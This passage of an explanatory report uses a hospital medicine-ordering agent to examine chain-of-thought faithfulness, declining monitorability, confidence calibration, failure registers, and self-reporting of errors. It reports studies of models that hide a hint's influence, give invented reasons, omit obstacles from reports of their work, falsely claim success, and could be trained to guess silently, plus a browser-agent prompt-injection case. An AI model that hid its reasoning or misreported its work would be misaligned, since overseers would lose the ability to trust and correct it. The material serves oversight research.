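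The clerk's note about Ward 7 could work like one of these hints. If the ordering agent behaved as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, the note would be missing from its reasoning in three out of four cases where the note changed its decision.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that this test confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A model's calculation involves far more than a few sentences can describe, so its explanation has to leave things out. A hint can also shape the written steps without appearing in them. For example, the clerk's note might lead the agent to write "40 boxes" instead of "40 vials". That sentence would then be a real step toward the decision, even though it doesn't mention the note.

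To test this, they first reproduced the pessimistic result. On three small models, at least 80% of explanations failed the hint test in every setting. They then put the failures through two other tests:

- They replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had contributed to it. This happened in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one.
- They altered the model's weights to make it unlearn one written step at a time, then checked whether its answer changed. For one model, at least half of the explanations they could test contained a step that mattered.

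The two tests often disagreed. One model did relatively well on the first and badly on the second, while another did the reverse. Zaman and Srivastava take this as evidence that no single measure captures faithfulness. They don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful.

They also had each model answer the same question 128 times. If *n* of the answers follow the hint and *c* of those mention it, the chance of finding at least one mention among *k* of them is

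faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Zaman and Srivastava average this over all the questions. If 10 answers in 100 mention the hint, one answer has a 10% chance of mentioning it, but 16 answers have an 84% chance of including at least one mention. With the professor's opinion as the hint, one model reached nearly 90% at 16 answers, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in the formatting, extra answers made little difference.

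The high figure shows that the model can mention the hint, which supports the view that many explanations are merely incomplete. But it is of limited help to an investigator, because the ordering agent acted on one chain of thought, and 15 others it might have written are not a record of its reasoning that day.

Another part of the study used causal mediation analysis, which divides a hint's effect into the part that passes through the written steps and the part that bypasses them. Some of the effect passed through the written steps even when they never mentioned the hint. This is good evidence that not every such explanation is made up afterwards. But incompleteness can't explain the false arguments in Anthropic's second experiment, which included invented reasons rather than just omitting real ones.

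### Changing one input

The hospital can learn more about its own case with a counterfactual test, in which it changes one input, reruns the step, and checks whether the answer and the explanation change together.

| | The explanation changes to match | The explanation stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer changes** | The explanation reflects a real cause | The explanation leaves out a cause |
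| **The answer stays the same** | The explanation cites something that made no difference | The input probably played no part |

For the missed order, the investigator gives the model the recorded text up to step 14, with one change, and lets it write step 15 again. Because reruns can differ, each version needs many of them. Suppose 20 runs of each gave these results:

| Change | Runs that assume boxes | Conclusion in those runs | What the explanation cites |
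|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 20 | 400 vials | The catalogue |
| Catalogue lists boxes of twenty | 18 of 20 | 800 vials | The catalogue |
| Clerk's note removed | 6 of 20 | 400 vials | The catalogue |

The explanation at step 15 was right that the catalogue determined how many vials the model counted per box. But the note had a large effect on whether the model assumed boxes at all. No explanation included this effect, though it was more useful to know.

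Even these clear results don't prove that the note caused the original mistake. The model misread the figure in 18 runs with the note and 6 without it, so the note accounts for about 12 of the 18 misreadings, or two-thirds, assuming it never prevents one. The investigator could fairly report that the note was probably a cause.

The investigator can also change "400 vials" to "40 vials" in the written reasoning at the end of step 15 and let the agent continue. If it now places an order, the decision depended on that sentence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommends tests of this kind, and warns that if such edits rarely change the result, the written reasoning may be more for show than part of how the agent reaches its decisions.

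Testing ten inputs with 20 runs each, plus 20 unchanged runs, would take 440,000 tokens at 2,000 tokens a step. That is about as much text as the agent writes in four or five ordinary tasks, a small amount for an investigation. Testing all 50,000 daily steps this way would take 22 billion tokens, or 220 times the agent's normal output. The hospital could test after incidents and on a small random sample, but not continuously.

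Changing one input at a time can also miss a cause. If the note and the catalogue were each enough to make the model assume boxes, removing either one alone would change nothing. Testing pairs would reveal this, but ten inputs form 45 pairs. Because the test doesn't examine the model's internals, it can show that the note mattered but not how it affected the decision. To learn that, a developer would need something like an attribution graph of the step.

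### Reasoning that leaves no text

The argument that hard tasks need written reasoning weakens as models learn to do more without it. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured this for 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 sets of test questions. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of correctly answering questions that take a person about three minutes. This time horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Redwood Research suggests that AI companies track it as a minimum estimate of how much reasoning a model could do unseen.

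For *Loss of Oversight* (AISI, May 2026), Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profits and universities. From these interviews, the researchers concluded that chain of thought was the most informative signal available to monitors but was under significant pressure, and that current oversight would probably erode unless developers acted. They listed more than twenty ways this could happen. They also judged that methods for reading a model's internals were not mature enough to make up for the loss.

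The experts disagreed about the most drastic possibility, a move to "latent reasoning" models that reason entirely in activations. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that this change would remove one of the strongest sources of oversight. The May report relies on expert judgement and published research, so it can't establish how quickly any of this will happen.

AISI followed it with measurements. On 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported that many of the properties that monitoring relies on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out their working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the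 study. No model AISI had tested before could solve problems that would take such a student more than about 6 minutes.

At the doubling rate Redwood Research found, going from 6 minutes to 40 would take almost three years. The comparison is rough, because AISI estimated difficulty for one kind of mathematics and Redwood Research used a wide mix of tasks. Still, a jump of that size in one model is a reason not to rely on the older trend.

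OpenAI's account has also become less optimistic. In December 2025, *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind a set of OpenAI's tests, found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale then used. By November 2026, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI expected models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more intelligent. The paper found that models do more unwritten reasoning as they get better at predicting text in their initial training, and that some changes in architecture also increase unwritten reasoning.

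According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but that the company did not intend this. OpenAI disputes a press report that a new technique made Astra's reasoning less transparent. Some recent models can also alter or shorten their written reasoning.

The 40-minute figure matters little for the mistake on Ward 7, because even a much weaker model could convert 40 boxes into 400 vials without writing anything down. The hospital was always relying on the model's habit of writing down its working. The new ability matters more for long chains of planning, such as deciding how to divide a scarce drug among 30 wards. Until recently, an investigator could assume that a model had to write down some of its working to produce such a plan.

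AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability by what an observer can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, so a model that doesn't write out its reasoning can still be partly monitorable. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself.

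A hospital can at least watch for the decline in its own system. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model grade chains of thought for legibility (whether a reader can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain the reasoning needed to reach the answer). The sentence at step 15 would score well for legibility but less well for coverage, because it gives no reason for assuming boxes. If average coverage fell after the supplier updated the model, the hospital would know its traces had become less useful. High grades on both measures don't show that an explanation is true.

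The hospital could also choose a model whose decisions are easier to trace. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons at greater length can perform as well as a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The smaller model uses more computing power overall, so the hospital would pay more for a more informative trace.

### The gap between raw reasoning and what users see

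Most people who use an AI system never see its raw chain of thought. They see the final answer, sometimes with a summary of the reasoning, and either can leave out important details. A summary of the ordering task might read "Ward 7 checked; about a month's supply in stock". That describes step 15 fairly, but it omits the word "boxes", which would have alerted a pharmacist.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the reasoning and answers of 12 models whose raw reasoning anyone can read. In 10,506 cases, a misleading hint led a model to a wrong answer. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of these cases. In 11.8% of them, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint. Raw reasoning did much better here than in Anthropic's 2025 study, but the models and hints differed, so the comparison doesn't show that faithfulness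 has improved.

The kind of hint made a large difference to where the models acknowledged it. They acknowledged a professor's opinion in both texts in 58.8% of cases, but with hints of a type that Young labels "unethical", 62.7% of cases had an acknowledgment only in the reasoning.

*Lie to Me* (2026) found the widest gaps in three models:

| Model | Reasoning that acknowledges the hint | Answers that acknowledge the hint |
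|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

If the ordering agent ran on one of these models, its note to the pharmacist would almost never mention an influence that was plain in the log. Agents can also leave things out when they report on their own work. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety documentation for those two models, quotes the company as saying they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

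Summaries of a model's reasoning also hamper researchers. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) compared how much monitors gained from reading the reasoning of two models. METR had GPT-5's full reasoning but only summaries of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and the monitors gained much less from the summaries. METR could not tell whether the summaries had lost useful details or whether Claude's actions had already revealed what the monitors were looking for.

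Developers withhold the raw reasoning text partly to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's output. Raw reasoning is especially valuable for this because it includes the steps as well as the answer. Exame reports that OpenAI also temporarily asked AISI, a government evaluator, to process full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, and that AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

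A stronger reason for keeping the reasoning text from users is safety. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out that letting the public read a model's reasoning puts pressure on its developer to make it look safe and to remove anything legally or reputationally awkward. The easiest way to do that is to train the model to write reasoning that looks acceptable, which could make the text less faithful to the model's actual reasoning. The paper therefore doesn't recommend for or against showing it to users.

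### When training rewards the text

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. Suppose a developer gives the ordering agent 1 point for finishing a task and subtracts 0.2 for the time spent looking up a missing unit. To discourage guessing, the developer could then subtract either 0.5 when the agent's written reasoning mentions a guess, or 1 when the order is wrong. Suppose also that 30% of guesses are wrong.

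| What the agent does | Score if the text is penalised | Average score if wrong orders are penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses the unit and writes that it is guessing | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Guesses the unit and doesn't mention it | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Looks up the unit | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Penalising reasoning that admits a guess makes silent guessing the best choice, so training would remove the warning and leave the behaviour. If the developer penalises wrong orders instead, looking up the unit becomes the best choice and training does not reward hiding a guess. But the developer must then know which orders were wrong, and in many tasks that is much harder than reading the reasoning.

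A developer can cause the same problem without scoring the reasoning directly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* explains that the same weights often produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training answers to please readers can change the reasoning too. Human raters who see the reasoning may also let it influence their scores for the answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also warns in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that technical and commercial pressures could end the ability to monitor a model's reasoning this way.

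Training on the chain of thought could still be justified. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* accepts that correcting a model's reasoning might make it reason more safely, and that a large gain in safety could justify a small loss of monitorability. It also cautions that a firm promise to preserve chain of thought in its present form could rule out better safety methods. Nobody yet knows how much training pressure would make the chain of thought useless as evidence.

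The hospital could accidentally add to this pressure. If pharmacists rate the agent's explanations and the supplier trains on the ratings, the model will learn to write explanations that pharmacists like, whether or not they are true. The contract could require the supplier to keep the raw reasoning in a sealed log for investigators, and to exclude both the log and the ratings from training. The pharmacist's screen could instead take its facts from the outer path, for example that the database returned 40 without a unit and the agent counted 400 vials.

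## Reporting uncertainty, assumptions and known failure modes

At step 15, the ordering agent wrote that Ward 7 had 400 vials, "about a month's supply", with no sign of doubt. It could have added a confidence figure, a note that it was assuming 40 meant boxes, or a warning that it tends to misread figures without units. Any of these would have given a pharmacist a reason to check the shelf. They are easy to display, but useful only if they are accurate.

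### Four ways to get a confidence figure

The model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so the software can compute a confidence figure immediately, with almost no extra computation. The simplest method multiplies the probabilities together. Three tokens at 90% each give 73%, and ten give 35%, so a long answer gets a low figure merely because it is long. Averaging over the tokens reduces this bias. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that a model can also express one meaning in many forms. If the probability is split between "40 boxes" and "forty boxes", each wording gets a lower probability even though both give the same quantity.

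Asking the model how sure it is takes only a few more tokens and works even if the supplier reveals no probabilities. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested this on 100 trivia questions with two families of models. The AUC (the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one) was 0.96 for one and 0.94 for the other. But the models made only nine and eight errors respectively, so these figures could easily be too high. Rewording the confidence question without changing its meaning moved the stated confidence by 4 to 8 points on average. With an 80% cut-off, this changed 4% to 9% of decisions to accept or reject an answer.

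A third method has the model answer the same question several times and measures how far the answers agree. Semantic entropy does this by meaning. The software groups answers that imply each other, finds the share *P*(*m*) of answers with each meaning *m*, and computes

*H* = −Σ *P*(*m*) log₂ *P*(*m*)

If all ten answers mean the same thing, *H* is 0. An even split between two meanings gives 1, and a nine-to-one split gives 0.47. The samples can run in parallel, so the delay is about the time needed to write one more answer, but *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) puts the computation at 6 times that of a plain answer for five samples and 11 times for ten. If the ordering agent repeated the whole step ten times at each of its 2,000 daily stock readings, it would write 40 million tokens a day on top of its usual 100 million.

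Agreement also fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. When the investigator reran step 15 with nothing changed, 18 of 20 runs assumed boxes, so this method would have given 90% confidence in the misreading. Meyer and colleagues found the same problem with real models in the trivia test, where all three extra samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

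Finally, if the supplier allows access to the model's activations, a probe can use them to compute a confidence score as the model writes. The closest tested examples are the linear probes that Obeso and colleagues trained to detect invented facts.

| Method | Delay | Extra cost | AUC in recent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | Almost none | 0.68 to 0.71 (small model, trivia) |
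| Asking the model | A few tokens | Almost none | 0.58 (small model, trivia); 0.94 to 0.96 (100 trivia questions) |
| Agreement across samples | About one more answer | 5 to 10 times a plain answer | 0.70 (small model, trivia); 0.77 to 0.79 (100 trivia questions, three samples) |
| Linear probe | None | Almost none once trained | 0.86 to 0.95 (invented facts and wrong answers, 70-billion-parameter model) |

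The small-model figures come from *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which tested all of these methods except the probe on Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. In the same paper, methods that ask the model to judge itself worked better on larger models of the same family, which may partly explain why asking did so badly in this test and so well in the other. Of the 21 methods compared, two measures of agreement between samples did best overall, but the ranking changed with the type of task.

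How well a method works also depends on the type of answer. For long, open-ended answers about images, *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* found that asking the model was hardly better than guessing. None of these tests involved stock readings, so the hospital would have to try any of the methods on its own data before relying on it.

### Calibration, and why it isn't enough

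A confidence figure is calibrated if, among all the answers stated at 90%, 90% are right, and likewise for every other figure. The usual measure of how far a system falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

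ECE = Σ (*n*_g / *n*) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Suppose the ordering agent gives 1,000 answers. It gives 600 of them with 90% confidence, and 78% of those are right. It gives the other 400 with 60% confidence, and 62% of those are right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Actually right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600 | 78% | 12 points | 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 |
| 60% | 400 | 62% | 2 points | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 |
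| | | | **ECE** | **8.0 points** |

The size of the groups affects the ECE. If the tester put all 1,000 answers in one group, the average confidence would be 78% and the accuracy 71.6%. The gap would be only 6.4 points, because the slight underconfidence in one set of answers would cancel some of the overconfidence in the other. A supplier that reports an ECE should therefore state how it grouped the answers.

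A system can have an ECE of zero without helping anyone find its errors. If the agent attached 71.6%, its overall accuracy, to all 1,000 answers, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could tell which answers to check. Confidence labels on individual steps can have the same problem. One in 50,000 of the agent's steps is harmful, so a label of "99.998% confident" on every step would be calibrated, but the misreading of the blood thinner would have had the same label as every other step.

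A confidence score can also rank answers fairly well but be badly wrong when read as a percentage. In the tests on the small Qwen model, a score based on average token probability had an AUC of 0.71, among the better results, but an ECE of 74 points.

The Brier score captures both problems. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The agent's original figures score 0.206. The constant 71.6% scores slightly better, at 0.203, even though a pharmacist can't use it to tell which answers are more likely to be right. Keeping the two groups but correcting their labels to 78% and 62% scores best, at 0.197. A supplier can make this correction using past answers if somebody has checked which were right, which in the hospital means counting the stock on the shelves.

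### From one step to fifty

Suppose the agent is 99% confident in each step of a 50-step task, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, and one wrong step spoils the task. The chance of success could be anywhere from 50% to 99%, depending on how the errors are distributed across tasks. If they all occur in the same 1% of tasks, the other 99% succeed. If no two errors occur in the same task, a 1% error rate over 50 steps spoils half of the tasks. Multiplying the confidence figures gives 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, but this assumes that errors are independent.

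*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) proves that calibrated confidence in each step does not determine how likely the whole task is to succeed. Its example is an agent whose two steps both depend on one coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so a stated confidence of 50% in each is calibrated, and multiplying the two confidences gives 25%. But the task succeeds half the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails.

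A valid multiplication uses a different figure for each step, the chance λₜ that step *t* goes wrong given that every earlier step went right:

*R* = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ₅₀)

For the ordering agent to complete 99.9% of its tasks without a harmful step, the average λ must be about 0.002%. But the agent doesn't know whether its earlier steps went right. By step 16 it had already written "400 vials", and a ward with 400 vials needs no order. Given that input, the agent could have been justifiably almost certain of its decision not to order, even though the task had already failed.

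The direct approach is to ask the agent at every step how likely the whole task is to succeed. Lin and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, on 300 questions that required looking up several articles. The agent took up to six steps per question and answered 66% correctly. They compared its stated chance of success with a formula based only on the number of steps it had taken.

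| Estimate of task success | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated confidence | 12.5 points | 0.59 |
| The same, corrected with past results | 2.8 points | 0.59 |
| Formula using only the step number | 4.6 points | 0.56 |

The correction fixed the percentages but didn't improve the ranking of the runs, so the corrected figure had much the same weakness as a constant. The agent was also overconfident at the start and end of its runs and underconfident in the middle, and these errors partly cancelled out in the average. Most of these runs had only three steps. In further tests with other models and a limit of 50 steps, the agent's confidence still didn't consistently beat the step-counting formula.

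In the 50-step tests, set in a simulated household, errors tended to cluster in the same runs, so multiplying the steps' success rates made the agent look less reliable than it was. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead estimates confidence from signals across the whole run. This is promising for grading a finished task, but a ward needs the warning before the agent closes the task.

Deciding when to stop requires more than an accurate risk figure. Lin and colleagues argue that the decision should depend on how much an intervention would improve the expected outcome. If a pharmacist's check takes three minutes and running out of a blood thinner is as bad for the hospital as losing 1,500 minutes of work, a check that always finds the error is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 0.2%. For gloves that a nurse can borrow from the next ward in half an hour, the threshold is 10%, so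 a single alarm level would be wrong for most products.

The right response also depends on the source of the doubt. If the agent doesn't know a drug's usual pack size, it can look it up. If the unit is missing from the database, more thought won't help, and the agent has to ask someone who can see the shelf. Reporting "55% confident, assuming 40 means boxes" shows the pharmacist what to check, while "55% confident" alone doesn't identify the source of the doubt.

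### A live register of failure modes

The hospital should continuously monitor assumptions that fail often or with serious results. It can list these failures in a register, a table that software consults while the agent runs. Each entry needs a trigger condition, an observed frequency, the evidence behind it, a detector and a response.

The entry below concerns pack sizes. The agent converts boxes to vials using the figure in the wholesaler's catalogue, which works only while the boxes on the shelf match the catalogue. The numbers are assumptions, like the earlier ones.

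| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | The agent counts boxes on a shelf at the wrong pack size |
| Trigger condition | The catalogue lists a different pack size from the hospital's last delivery of that drug |
| Observed frequency | The condition arises for about 6 drugs a month; under it, the agent miscounted in 164 of 200 test tasks (82%) |
| Evidence | Recorded tasks that the supplier reran with altered catalogue pages; one incident on Ward 3; test date and model version |
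| Detector | Software compares the two pack sizes whenever the agent opens a catalogue page |
| Response | Software holds the task within 5 seconds; the duty pharmacist confirms the pack size on the shelf within 4 hours |

The frequency has two parts. The 82% is how often the agent fails once the condition holds, and with 200 tests the true rate could be between about 76% and 87%. The 6 drugs a month is how often the condition arises. A supplier that reported only an overall error rate would hide this failure among thousands of tasks in which pack sizes never changed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also warns that aggregate performance measures can obscure rare failures.

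Suppose the wholesaler switches the blood thinner from boxes of ten to boxes of twenty overnight. Ward 7 has 8 of the old boxes left, or 80 vials, which is below its reorder level of 100. The next morning the database returns "8 boxes". This time the result includes the unit, so it satisfies the contract's unit clause. The agent opens the catalogue, reads "20 per box", and is about to conclude that the ward has 160 vials and needs no order. At 13 vials a day, the ward's 80 vials would run out in about six days.

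The detector finds that the catalogue's 20 vials per box doesn't match the 10 on the last delivery note, so the software pauses the task and sends the pharmacist a message: "Ward 7 has 8 boxes. The catalogue now lists 20 vials per box, but the last delivery had 10. If these are old boxes, the ward has 80 vials, enough for six days. Confirm by 1 p.m." The register also marks the entry as active for every other ward that stocks the drug, since they may have a mix of old and new boxes. When the pharmacist replies, the software adds the result to the entry's record.

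The detector compares two numbers that the hospital already has. It uses no confidence score or other information from inside the model, so it would work even if the agent reported complete confidence in its count. But someone must first have discovered that changed pack sizes cause the agent to make errors and worked out how to recognise them. Some entries will have no such detector. For example, "Sometimes invents a delivery date" has no clear trigger, so the best available response may be to check every delivery date against the wholesaler's confirmation.

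The entries also go out of date. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* says that nobody should presume evidence from one configuration still holds after a material change. If the supplier updates the model, the register should list the 82% as untested until the supplier reruns the 200 tasks. The supplier can't delete an entry just because the new model is bigger, because Orgad and colleagues note that some failures, including hallucinations, persist or get worse as models grow.

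### What developers publish now

The nearest thing to a register that most developers publish is a system card, a document released with a model or product that describes its capabilities, test results and risks. For agents, even these are rare. The AI Agent Index, an academic survey led from Cambridge, examined 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with developers up to the end of 2025. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* gives these results:

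| Disclosure | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| No internal safety results | 25 |
| No data from third-party testing | 23 |
| Known security incidents or concerns | 5 |

The four agents with their own cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Business agents, the category closest to the ordering agent, lacked 63% of the safety information the researchers looked for, compared with 43% for chat agents. The Index measures disclosure, not safety, because developers may have run tests without publishing them. Some may also have published more since.

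Many developers publish a card for the underlying model instead. Leon Staufer, who led the update, objects that safety-critical behaviour also comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies. In the pack-size failure, for example, the model multiplies correctly, the catalogue is accurate, and the database has the right number of boxes. The mistake arises only when the agent combines them, so there would be no reason to include it in a card for the model alone.

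Even a good card records only what its developer knew on the day of release. The University of Cambridge describes how security researchers found in 2025 that malicious text on a web page could hijack a browser agent and make it carry out commands. An honest card written before such a discovery can still leave out the risk users most need to know about. The Index found that developers had documented this type of weakness for only two of the 30 agents.

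A developer could fix much of this by publishing the register alongside the card and dating every change. The card would give the test results at release, and the register would list the problems people had found since and whether the developer had fixed them. However, attackers could also read about security flaws in the register. Software companies usually compromise by telling affected customers at once how to protect themselves and publishing the details after a repair is ready.

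### Failures that nobody has listed

A register of failure modes can list only those that someone has found, so even continuous disclosure will leave out any that are still undiscovered.

The hospital can estimate how much is missing from its register of failures. Suppose it has confirmed 40 failures, and 6 of them are of a kind that has occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method for predicting how often something new will turn up, gives a 6 in 40 chance, or 15%, that the next failure will be of an unlisted kind. The hospital could show that figure at the top of the register, but the figure covers only failures that staff would notice and assumes that conditions stay much the same.

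Supporters of continuous disclosure can reply that a system doesn't need to predict how it will fail if it can detect unfamiliar inputs. The detector that Flehmig and colleagues propose could warn the hospital about a new database layout or a drug the agent has never handled, even if nobody had listed the resulting errors.

But detecting unfamiliar inputs is not the same as detecting wrong answers. Flehmig and colleagues distinguish two kinds of drift in inputs. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right answers stay the same, as when the database format changes from "40 vials" to "Vials: 40". In a semantic shift, the right answers change, as when a box of the same drug starts to hold twenty vials. A detector that reacts to appearance would probably flag the harmless new format and miss the new pack size, since thousands of other catalogue pages also list boxes of twenty.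 For this reason, researchers mostly try to detect semantic shifts and regard alarms about harmless changes as false positives. Flehmig and colleagues add that familiar and unfamiliar data must be clearly separated, because a detector can't learn to tell them apart where they overlap.

The original mistake would probably have gone undetected too. If the database omits the unit in 20 of every 1,000 tasks, a "40" with no unit is a familiar input that the agent handles badly.

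False alarms limit the method further. Suppose 10 of the 2,000 daily stock readings are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 9 of them but also flags 2% of the rest. It would raise about 49 alarms a day, 40 of them about ordinary readings, and the agent might have handled most of the other 9 correctly. An alarm doesn't show whether the agent handled the reading correctly, so a person would still have to judge each one.

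The reply therefore holds only for unlisted failures that begin with a strange input. To find the others, the hospital has to look at results. A nurse who counts a few randomly chosen shelves each week can find errors of any kind on those shelves, including errors made when the input was familiar and the agent was confident, but will miss errors on the other shelves.

### Models that report their own errors

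A model might also identify a mistake of its own that no detector was built to find. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to do this. After the model answers, the software prompts it for a separate report, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. During training, a second model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a fault.

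In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model got the lengths wrong but wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as if it had counted. In its confession, it reported that the sentences didn't have those lengths.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks meant to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all test runs, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. If so, the share of misbehaviour it failed to confess would be 8.8% if it misbehaved in half of the runs, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and says that in almost all the missed confessions the model was genuinely confused, for example because its instructions were ambiguous or it hadn't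 noticed a mistake.

That is the weak point for the hospital, because the ordering agent didn't notice its mistake either. It might still have listed "assumed that 40 meant boxes" among its judgement calls, which would have been enough to alert a pharmacist. At 300 tokens a task, confessions would add only 0.3% to what the agent writes.

A model can also confess to something it hasn't done. OpenAI attributes most confession errors, both false and missed, to honest confusion. Some models are poor at assessing themselves. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B has a limited capacity for introspection. Suppose the ordering agent confessed falsely in 2% of its 1,000 daily tasks. Staff would receive about 20 false confessions a day, compared with one real harmful step, and would spend an hour checking them at three minutes each.

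Staff can check a false confession, but they can only verify a report of "no problems" by going through the whole task again. A lie detector that read the model's activations could help, but Cooney and colleagues found that current ones are not reliable enough. They tested detectors on models that had been told to lie and on 13 models they had trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. Three detectors based on activations or token probabilities had a typical balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on the models told to lie, where guessing would score 0.5. On the models trained to hide something, this fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but partly because the researchers had selected models that wrote their hidden beliefs there.

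The best way to train honest self-reports is still an open question. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, got their best results from further training on examples that discourage deception and from prompts that encourage honesty. *Split Personality Training* (2026) uses a set of additional weights to produce honest self-reports, and the software turns these weights off while the main model works. Training them therefore can't reduce the main model's performance, which is a risk when the same weights produce both the answer and the self-report.

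Whichever method the supplier uses, the hospital can't assume that the next version of the model will report its failures as reliably as the last. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters 20 times by the same procedure. The training rewarded correct solutions to an arithmetic puzzle and neither rewarded nor penalised honesty about failure. The 20 versions solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they acknowledged ranged from 26% to 90%. The share of failures that ended with a false claim of success ranged from 9% to 28%, and from 2% to 59% among 19 versions of a larger model with 7 billion parameters.

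Tiny differences in rounding were enough to cause this. When Feng and colleagues changed only how the computer divided up its sums, the rate of admitted failures ranged from 19% to 85%. These were small models solving puzzles, and the spread may be narrower in commercial models. Still, a supplier could retrain the ordering agent's model, confirm that it orders as accurately as before, and not realise that it had stopped admitting its mistakes.

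Feng and colleagues reduced the variation by penalising the model during training for drifting from its original behaviour on failed answers. This made the smaller model somewhat worse at the puzzles and the larger one slightly better. They also found that a model will reliably keep a habit if training ties it to an explicit cue. With no rule about when to write "Thanks for the question", different versions used the phrase in between 0% and 90% of their answers. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use it, 19 of 20 versions followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. The supplier could therefore train the agent to report an assumption whenever a stock figure has no unit, which is a much clearer cue than a general instruction to admit mistakes. The supplier would still need to measure the rates of false and missed reports after every update and enter them in the register.

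## Whether people and monitors do better with more disclosure

Suppose the hospital had a complete log, a working probe, the agent's raw reasoning and an up-to-date register of failures. Somebody would still have to notice the misread stock figure among the 100 million tokens the agent writes in a day. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours can read 120,000 words, or about 160,000 tokens. The hospital would need 625 such readers every day to cover the one agent that reorders medicines.

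If one step in 50,000 is harmful, each reader, covering 80 steps a day, would encounter a harmful one about every 625 working days. People are poor at finding things this rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading a log is a different task, but a reader who encounters a harmful step less than once every two years could easily do worse.

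### Alarms about rare faults

An AI monitor can read every step, but it will also raise false alarms. Suppose it catches a share *d* of the harmful steps and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones. If a share *r* of all steps are harmful, the share of its alarms that are real is

*dr* / (*dr* + *f*(1 − *r*))

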